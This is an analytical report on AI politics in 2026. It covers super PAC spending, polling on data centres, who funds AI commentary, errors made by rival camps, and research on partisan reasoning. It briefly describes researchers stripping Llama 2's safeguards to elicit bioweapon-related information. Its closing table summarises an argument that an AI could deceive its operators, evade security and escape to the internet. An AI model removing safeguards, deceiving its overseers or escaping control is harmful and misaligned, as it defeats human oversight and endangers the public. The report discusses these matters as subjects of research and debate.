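| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |
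| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

The largest figure is mostly crypto money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Stan's total. The remaining difference between Stan's and Gage's totals probably comes from which groups each tracker counts as AI groups. White's tracker, which Stan used, includes about $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future in four Senate races. Estimates differ even for a single race, with those for the industry's spending on Graham in South Carolina ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

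In Gage's total, the safety and populist groups spent more on candidates than the Tech Right did, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, even though the Tech Right's Leading the Future was the more famous fund.

None of these totals includes the advertisements that candidates and party groups ran about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that ran advertisements about data centres, large technology companies or children's safety online, and cites estimates of $60 million in combined spending. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $140 million for Democratic-aligned advertising against data centres alone. Newsweek's figure includes outside groups, while Tech Oversight could not search streaming television and may have missed many advertisements. By either estimate, Democrats attacking the industry probably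 reached more voters than Leading the Future did.

### Whether AI decided any races

Democrats gained almost everywhere in November. They flipped more than 40 House seats, won a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010, and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that the winners in those three states had all taken a hard line on data centres. But Greg Abbott, the governor who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of data centres before the vote.

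The results table offers a rough test of whether the money affected the results. Guessing from party alone, with every Democrat winning and every Republican losing, gives the right result for 19 of the 21 candidates. The exceptions are Ricketts, a Republican who won and who also benefited from $13.5 million of crypto money spent against his opponent, and Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles who lost. The national swing can't explain Gomez's defeat, so it is the best evidence that a populist group's spending mattered, but a single close race is weak evidence.

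The populists' record of "11 for 11" is less impressive for the same reason. The record covers ten people, because both groups targeted Husted, and nine of the ten are Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. The actual chance would be higher, because a national swing affects all the races together.

Fairshake improved its record differently, by supporting candidates who were already going to win. It claimed success in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money went to losers. A super PAC that entered 80 safe races and 20 tossups should win all the safe races and about half the tossups, for a success rate of 90%, even if its money had no effect. The rate therefore reflects which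 races a group picked more than what its money achieved.

In polls about the election, far more people called AI or data centres important when they could name as many major factors as they liked than when they had to choose one. Over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote in both CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and NBC's exit poll. But Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, told a Newsweek panel that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In an October NBC poll, 3% called data centres the country's most important issue.

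If data centres decided the vote for just 3% of people, and those people split 70 to 30 for the Democrats instead of evenly, the Democratic margin would grow by 1.2 percentage points (3% of 40 points). That could tip a few very close races, but it couldn't produce a national landslide. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area and still voted Republican.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the best case for a larger effect. Voters' main complaint about data centres is electricity prices, so people who named the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centres partly in mind. Reason concedes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, but suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart.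 That could be right, but it is hard to test, because the argument would fit good results for those Democrats as well as bad ones.

The finding about advertising is also weak evidence against an effect. It comes from Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include technology companies. Tech Oversight also found advertisements on its themes in 86% of tossup Senate races, where winning margins are smaller than in safe seats whatever candidates advertise. A fair comparison would be whether the swing to Democrats was larger in districts with a data centre dispute than in similar districts without one.

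Newsweek's claim that voters punished the AI industry's allies has a similar gap. The magazine scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "boosters". Without knowing what share of the House Republicans who survived were also boosters, we can't tell whether boosters were more likely to lose.

### Salience and the limits of money

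Leicht predicted in 2025 that the Tech Right would lose ground once voters cared about AI, which implies that its campaign money should buy less as salience rises. Leading the Future's losses fit this prediction, but a Democratic wave explains them without any reference to salience, and it also explains the crypto industry's losses. Crypto was Leicht's own example of a low-salience issue, so by his reasoning the industry's money should have remained effective. Fairshake nevertheless lost three of its four competitive general-election races. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, two years after it had claimed credit for removing him, and he won.

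The networks' behaviour supports Leicht better than the results do. A group with tens of millions of dollars ordinarily wants to spend it on the races that decide control of Congress, but Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. If donors avoid close races because voters dislike their cause, the issue's salience has already reduced what their money can do. But the network ended the campaign with more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028, so it may have held back partly to save money.

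### Signs to watch before 2028

Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, describes two competing accounts from political science of how an issue comes to divide the parties. In one, which Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed to explain the politics of race after 1964, party leaders take opposite positions and their voters follow. In the other, which Saunders has defended with Alan Abramowitz, voters already hold fairly consistent views and move to whichever party comes to match those views. Saunders thinks AI now divides leaders within each party but has not yet sorted voters by party.

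Data centres will be the first test of these accounts, because politicians have already split by party over them. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties are close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, the other four subjects Newsweek scored. If voters follow their leaders, the share of Republicans who oppose local data centres should fall from the 54% Annenberg found. So far it has risen, and Republican politicians such as Abbott have moved towards their voters' position.

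The next vote in Congress on preempting state AI laws will test whether AI is becoming a party issue. It would show a party divide if nearly all Republicans, including populists such as Hawley, supported preemption and nearly all Democrats opposed it. A split within both parties would suggest that the camps still matter more. The local measures of 2027 and 2028 could also show a party divide if support for restrictions begins to track the presidential vote by precinct.

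The most useful polls are those that mention no politician. If the gap between the parties on Pew's concern question, or on Maryland's question about disclosure, grew from one point to 15, that would be a real change. A growing gap in confidence in the government would mean much less, since it could just as easily reflect who is president. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found voters about evenly divided on which party would handle AI better, with Democrats at 51% and Republicans at 46%. In November, a Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The two polls' questions and sponsors differ too much to establish a trend, but an independent pollster could check for one by repeating the Fox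 News question.

Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters say it is important for the 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs, so the presidential primaries will probably force candidates to take positions on AI. If the two nominees choose opposite plans, pollsters can survey the same voters before and after to see whether they change their minds about AI or switch parties.

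## How popular commentary rewards taking sides

Voters who want to judge the 2028 candidates' plans for AI can't test a frontier model themselves, and few will read a bill, so they depend on people who do. Many of those people work for, invest in or take money from someone with a stake in the outcome.

### Who pays for the commentary

The biggest audiences are on social media. X, where Jacob Coxon posted his warning, belongs to Elon Musk, who also owns an AI developer. Many of the industry's left-wing critics prefer Bluesky. Podcasts and newsletters reach far fewer people, but they probably supply many of the arguments that others repeat.

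| Outlet | Closest camp | Money and ties |
|---|---|---|
| *All-In*, podcast | Tech Right | Technology investors host it, including David Sacks |
| TBPN, daily talk show | Accelerationists | OpenAI owns it |
| a16z's podcasts and articles | Accelerationists | Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups |
| Transformer, newsletter | Safety movement | Coefficient Giving is its main funder |
| 80,000 Hours, podcast | Safety movement | A careers charity close to effective altruism runs it |
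| *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, podcast | AI ethics camp | Emily Bender hosts it with Alex Hanna of the institute Timnit Gebru founded |
| *Blood in the Machine*, newsletter | Populist left | Brian Merchant writes it, and readers pay for it |
| *War Room*, talk show | Populist right | Steve Bannon hosts it, and advertisers pay for it |

OpenAI bought TBPN in April 2026. The show had only about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers, according to *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, but they included many founders, investors and executives. OpenAI (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions, but they now report to Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the show's advertising business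 will wind down, which leaves the hosts dependent on OpenAI for their income. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that viewers may take the show less seriously if it looks like a company mouthpiece. That gives OpenAI some reason to keep its promise.

Safety donors pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of early-career reporters at news organisations including Bloomberg, The Verge and NBC News. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, in a story in which the Future of Life Institute appeared. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained privately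 to NBC about the reporter's funding rather than the reporting, and NBC added a disclosure.

Tarbell says that its donors have no say over coverage and that the host newsrooms' editors control what fellows write. Tani, whose outlet, Semafor, briefly had a fellow, notes that some of the fellows' work has been positive about AI and some has criticised Anthropic. That is fairly good evidence that donors don't dictate the stories. But donors can still affect the news without seeing a draft, by funding reporters to cover AI rather than, say, housing.

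Newsrooms also take money from the industry. OpenAI and Microsoft provided $10 million in cash and software credits for a programme that places AI fellows at papers such as The Seattle Times, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The fellows work on the papers' business rather than their coverage, so the influence is less direct. Some owners also have ties to AI companies. Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, founded Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

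### What audiences reward

The philosopher Dan Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, offers a theory of why commentary becomes one-sided. People value beliefs for comfort or a sense of belonging as well as accuracy, but they can't believe something without reasons, however much they want to. When many people want the same belief, others compete to supply the reasons, and the audience rewards them with money and status.

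Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, apply this theory to AI's critics. Writers, artists and academics have good reason to fear for their incomes, so they want arguments against AI and are less careful about which ones they accept. Even true claims can mislead. Critics often discuss chatbots that spread disinformation, for instance, but seldom ask whether chatbots are more accurate than the sources people would otherwise use. Investors are an equally good market for arguments that suit their interests. TBPN's hosts bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds, and someone with money in AI start-ups would like to hear that regulation kills innovation.

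Even writers who never lie can feel this pressure. Suppose a newsletter has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year. If a column that concedes a point to the other camp makes 5% of them cancel, the writer loses $10,000 a year, and a single concession is unlikely to attract many new subscribers from the other side. A writer who depends on a few donors may risk losing a larger share of their income.

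One kind of commentary that sells well answers an argument by saying why its author makes it. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks Tarbell's fellows by following "the money up the chain" to Dustin Moskovitz. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, tries to "decode the motives" of everyone in the debate. It noted that Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for AI rules whose cost would probably protect their companies from start-ups. A year later OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, so this reading of their interests predicted their behavior poorly. Kumar and colleagues concede that their account of critics' motives refutes none of the critics' arguments, which they then examine one by one.

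Labels can do similar damage by grouping people who hold different views. The same 2023 essay puts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among "the doomsayers", along with Elon Musk, who it says wants to limit voting to parents, and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Hinton's worry about losing control of AI is unrelated to voting rights. Justen's label "Bluesky AI" also groups researchers who found racial bias in facial recognition with people who worry about data centres' water use, so a reader who catches a mistake about water may dismiss the research on bias too.

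People also adopt a camp's beliefs as a set. In *AI tribalism*, the programmer Nolan Lawson (2026) recalls distrusting AI coding tools because their promoters had earlier promoted cryptocurrency and the best engineers he knew were unimpressed. That was a reasonable way to judge tools he knew little about, but they improved, and within a year Claude was writing about 90% of his code.

Critics often hold that chatbots are unreliable, that they use enormous amounts of water and that training them on books is theft. These are separate questions, and if people answered each by tossing a coin, only a quarter would agree with the same camp on all three. Shared values can explain some of the agreement, since someone who distrusts large companies may well think they stole the books. But that distrust is not evidence of how much water a data centre uses. Accelerationists' views also cluster, and those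 who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often support chip sales to China.

Camps are also stricter with their opponents' evidence than with their own. Justen compares AI commentary to sport, where fans cheer when their side scores. When OpenAI released GPT-5, one side called it a disappointment and the other said it was exactly on trend. Three factual errors, each from a different camp, illustrate these habits and what happens when someone objects.

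### Jail for start-up founders

The claim that SB 1047 would jail start-up founders began with a clause in the bill that would have made developers of very large models describe the risks to the state under penalty of perjury. In June 2024 Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The introduction warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency could land a developer in jail, which is roughly right if the developer does it knowingly. But Midha then objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models, and said no rational founder would "risk jail time" for that.

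Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, dropped the qualification. It organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that more than 130 founders signed. Andreessen Horowitz also set up a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives.

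The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. He added that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but it didn't withdraw the warning. It argued that executives would have to swear to vague judgements about future risks and might face charges for leaving one out, and that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million. This is a better argument than Y Combinator's, though a start-up can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The industry group Chamber of Progress also kept up the perjury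 warning. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with Wiener about the perjury clause, but noted that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse it. By then legislators had replaced the criminal penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings thought misconceptions like this one had helped change the bill, so the investors gained something from a claim that one of them had partly conceded was wrong.

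Wiener's correction also seems to have contained an error. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. But according to Brookings, the bill allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, until a later amendment that Anthropic requested. The bill's supporters had little reason to look for a mistake that made the bill sound milder. *Lies and deception*, a commentary supporting the bill, accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying and quoted Wiener's letter against Y Combinator.

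### Bioweapons studies without a comparison

In 2023 two papers gave safety advocates apparent evidence that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. One described a classroom exercise with about three groups of students. The other, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), described a hackathon in which participants used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to try to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but the one the researchers had altered to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information.

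The hackathon showed that people can remove a model's safeguards, but it could not show that the model was more dangerous than the internet, because nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. If 60% of people succeed with a model and 55% would have succeeded without it, the model adds five percentage points, but a study with no comparison group would measure only the 60%.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, cited the classroom exercise in a paper on the risks of open models. The blogger 1a3orn traced the paper's biology citations and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* that most of the evidence led back to a single experiment with no control group. 1a3orn asked for evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from making weapons. The post also attributed a motive, accusing Open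 Philanthropy of funding research that would give the same result whatever the truth was.

Safety advocates took this criticism better than the investors had taken Wiener's. Several agreed that the studies lacked the necessary controls. One of the hackathon paper's authors conceded that a control group using search engines would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study didn't show that current open models increased the risk. The author still stood by the warning about future models.

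Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* also corrected 1a3orn. One pointed out that the governance paper had not proposed banning existing open models, and 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models. 1a3orn had also approvingly cited a paper for arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute behind that paper too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it funds only research that reaches one conclusion.

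Later studies included the missing comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including a trial by the think tank RAND and a trial of Anthropic's models. Two more studies tested novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used questions and coding problems, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people in a laboratory over eight weeks.

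| Study | Task | People with AI compared with people without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planning how to acquire a weapon | Scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answering biology questions | Accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% |
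| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work that models making a virus | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The written tests and the laboratory trial needn't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing results from such different tasks. A person who can answer a question about cells may still be unable to keep them alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models.

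The trial also didn't rule out that AI helped. The AI group tended to get further through the procedures, and 69% of it grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or doubled it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

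Some safety advocates then asked for different evidence. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that novices were probably the wrong people to test, because help for experts matters more. That may be right, but the same objection applies to the classroom exercise that caused alarm in 2023.

The AI company Reflection has since made the 2023 mistake in reverse. It compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, in a trial with 20 people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that, because both might help a lot.

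### A thousand towns' worth of water

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, came out in May 2025 and became a bestseller. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 people. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, publicly challenged the figure that November.

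Simple arithmetic shows the error. If each resident uses 200 litres a day, the town uses about 6.4 billion litres a year. A thousand times that is 6.4 trillion litres a year, or about 200 cubic metres every second, roughly three times the average flow of the Thames in London. The mistake came from confusing litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. A critic of AI companies who already believed that data centres use up towns' water had little reason to check the figure.

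Hao acknowledged the error publicly and thanked Masley. With the figure corrected by a factor of a thousand, the data centre could still have used about as much water as the whole town, which is a serious demand in a dry region and a good argument for the project's opponents.

Kumar and colleagues, who draw on Masley's work, estimate that a text query uses 10 to 25 millilitres of water. By their figures, the water needed to produce one hamburger would cover at least 100,000 queries. This is a good reason not to feel guilty about using a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether a particular town's water supply can support a data centre. When residents ask about their supply, critics of the water argument sometimes respond by talking about individual chatbot use.

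### When motives matter

Anyone can check the wording of a bill or redo a water-use calculation, so it matters little who made the claim. Other claims rest on evidence that outsiders can't see. Biosecurity researchers keep some details secret to avoid helping an attacker, and companies keep many of their test results private. In those cases people have to decide whether to trust the speaker, and the speaker's funding and record are fair evidence. 1a3orn argued that an organisation that wants laws passed on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding. Few organisations could meet that standard, but 1a3orn also made the more practical suggestion that they pay trusted opponents to work on the question with them.

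Knowing someone's motive can also help a reader decide how carefully to check their public claims, but not whether those claims are true. Masley's arithmetic would still have been right even if Hao had dismissed him as an effective altruist with a reason to defend technology.

Opposing camps usefully look for each other's mistakes. 1a3orn, unpaid, wrote thousands of words about the biology citations, which a neutral reader would probably not have done. This works when the two sides read each other and the correction reaches the people who believed the claim. It works less well when an error suits both sides. Accelerationists and safety advocates can both gain from exaggerated claims about what AI can do, so the ethics camp is more likely to challenge them, even though some of its members have underestimated the technology.

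People can use the word "tribalism" to avoid an argument. One reader of Lawson's essay objected that it dismissed "real and important issues" about the social effects of software, and another suggested that many sceptics had simply had bad experiences with the tools. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers were biased, but they also knew better than most people how Uber would affect their earnings.

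The charge of tribalism is fair when someone's camp decides their answer to a factual question, such as how much water a data centre uses, but not when an author objects to a company copying their book without paying, or a family objects to a data centre raising their electricity bill. The author and the family could understand AI perfectly and still be in conflict with the companies, because somebody has to bear the cost.

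## What studies show about partisan reasoning on AI

A critic who repeats an exaggerated figure for a data centre's water use may be protecting their standing among other critics, or may have got the figure from someone they had good reason to trust. Psychologists have argued for years about how to distinguish these two explanations. They have mostly used questions about guns and climate change, and have only begun to study how people reason about AI.

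### Bias or different starting points

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls the less flattering explanation identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can do them serious harm if it offends their friends. People therefore tend to accept evidence for their group's position and find fault with evidence against it. In Kahan's theory, being clever doesn't prevent this, because clever people are better at finding fault.

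Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). Some participants saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, although the raw counts make the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. For some participants the researchers swapped the headings, which reversed the right answer.

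More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, they were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kashner and Stalinski's *Preempting polarization* cites an earlier Kahan study that also linked greater science literacy to sharper division over climate change.

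The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand doubt that such studies can show bias. They point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that Democrats and Republicans hold different beliefs about guns before they see any table. Evidence that suits someone's party usually also fits what they already believed, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a surprising result. For example, a physicist who reads that a particle has traveled faster than light should check the equipment before giving up on relativity.

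Kahan has a partial answer, because his participants only had to say what the table showed, and a belief about guns shouldn't change the arithmetic. But it could reasonably affect how carefully they read the table. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for the link between numeracy and political bias in a large, representative American sample and reported in 2023 that they had not found it, so the claim that clever people are more biased is in some doubt.

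Differences in trust can even make two careful people move apart after hearing the same news. Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is safe, and Ann and Bob both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Ann thinks the company would say so 90% of the time if the model were safe and 50% of the time if it weren't. Bob thinks companies mostly offer reassurance when they have something to hide, so he puts these figures at 60% and 90%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives each a new estimate that the model is safe:

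- Ann: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%
- Bob: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

Neither has reasoned badly, though at least one of them is wrong about the company.

An experiment can separate bias from different starting points only if it changes what people want to believe without changing how surprising the evidence is. *The Fake News Effect* (2024), by the economist Michael Thaler, did this by asking people to estimate politically charged figures, choosing numbers they thought were as likely to be too high as too low. A source that might or might not be honest then told them that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message should have changed how honest they thought the source was, but they trusted the source more when its message suited their party.

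So some of the bias Kahan describes is real, at least on subjects such as immigration and crime. A researcher could apply the same test to views about AI by asking people to estimate a data centre's water use and then telling them they had guessed too low. If critics of AI trusted that message more than one saying they had guessed too high, their prior beliefs couldn't explain the difference.

### Experiments on who backs a policy

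A simpler experiment would measure the effect of party cues, or information about which party backs a policy. A researcher would describe the same AI bill to every participant, tell a random third that Trump supports it, tell another third that leading Democrats do, and give the rest no names. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI policy in 2025 or 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 65-point party gap on one question, but that question can't replace the experiment because it named Harris and Trump to everyone.

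For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by well-known people with the names removed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man", 38% with Sam Altman's statement, 35% with David Sacks's and 32% with Marc Andreessen's. These figures can't be used to rank the camps by popularity, because hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, while Andreessen was calling AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created.

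Toscano and Stone could probably have detected an overall difference of about four percentage points if they had shown the names to a random half of their sample. Their publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against preemption, and it would have been useful to know how many Republicans agreed with Sacks only when they knew who was speaking.

The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support the bill. It had no comparison group that was asked the same question without Trump's name, so the poll can't show how much his name affected the answers.

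Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each statement changed that share, in percentage points.

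| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who started out worried. The statements therefore brought opinions closer together, whereas people protecting an identity should have resisted the statement that contradicted their view. But this is only weak evidence against Kahan's theory. The politicians were fictitious and had no party, so readers had little reason to protect an identity, and someone already sure that AI will destroy jobs can't become much more pessimistic.

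Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign petitions on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement cut the share willing to sign by about three percentage points. The researchers suggest that this is why politicians had avoided the subject of AI. That explanation was fair for 2024, but candidates have since found that they can win applause by opposing data centres.

Other researchers have varied the messenger without naming a party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news reduced support for regulation, but it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. This is weak evidence about Trump's influence as a messenger, since few people feel loyal to journalists in general.

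*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens favored all four kinds of AI moderation it asked about, such as preventing bias, more than others did. Their views match what their parties' leaders say, but they may have chosen a party that already agreed with them.

The content of a policy also matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including the United States, in which people judged packages of rules whose features varied at random. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation and international rules to national ones. Adding a politician's name as another feature would show how far people will compromise on policy to side with their party.

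On other subjects, party cues do affect people's opinions. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a free trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' positions on it. People supported it significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. A voter who knows nothing about an agreement can sensibly take a trusted party's opposition as a warning, so this result doesn't prove Kahan right. Many people need such help with AI. Only 24% of those Battiston and colleagues questioned knew that chatbots work by prediction.

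Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested the two explanations more directly in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They gave Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed. If people reason to protect their identity, a leader's disagreement should make them dismiss the argument. Participants instead treated the two as separate pieces of information. The leader's view moved their opinions, often by more than the argument did, but the argument persuaded them about as much as it did when the leader's view wasn't mentioned. If AI works the same way, a good argument for testing frontier models would still win over some Republicans after Trump had rejected it, though his opposition might reduce support by more than the argument raised it.

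Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial that could help separate the explanations in the case of AI. Participants reflect on an economic or a cultural group they belong to, or on neither, before answering questions about AI policy and dividing $100 among four charities. This reflection gives them no new facts about AI, so a change in their answers would be hard to attribute to better information. But it might remind them of real interests, such as a lorry driver's interest in keeping driverless lorries off the road.

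The planned sample is also small. With 800 participants, Wang expects an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it is at least 0.24 standard deviations. The strongest of the three effects that Battiston and colleagues tested, that of the pessimistic statement on demand for intervention, was about 0.14 standard deviations.

Experiments on party cues may be scarce because the cues were mixed until recently. In *How new issues become polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and found early support for AI policy in both parties, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue ends up in. For example, a bill on AI in hiring might be more likely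 to pass if it is treated as consumer protection rather than civil rights.

Wording alone can have a large effect. Kashner and Stalinski cite a study in which Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely to accept that the problem was real when researchers called it "global warming" instead of "climate change". The choice between "algorithmic discrimination" and "errors in automated hiring" could have a similar effect.

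### Taking the arguments apart

Experiments on voters can't explain why people who have studied AI for decades also disagree. To investigate this, *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many of the best-known optimists and pessimists. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and reduced it to conclusions and premises, and a third reconciled their results. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and added unstated premises that an argument needed.

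Next, the models paired optimists with pessimists on the same subject and looked for the premises each pair disagreed on. If settling one disagreement would also settle another, they treated the first as a root. They found two roots in the disagreement between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

| Andreessen | Yudkowsky | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that AI could end humanity can't be tested | The critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security | Root |
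| They contradict themselves by imagining an AI that is able to destroy the world but easily derailed by bugs | An AI that can find security flaws could reach the internet by itself | Root |
| Claims that can't be tested are speculation, not science | An AI that had escaped could improve itself until it was able to kill everyone | Follows from the dispute over testing |
| The claim that AI could destroy humanity is extraordinary | The same scenario is plausible | Follows from the dispute over contradiction |

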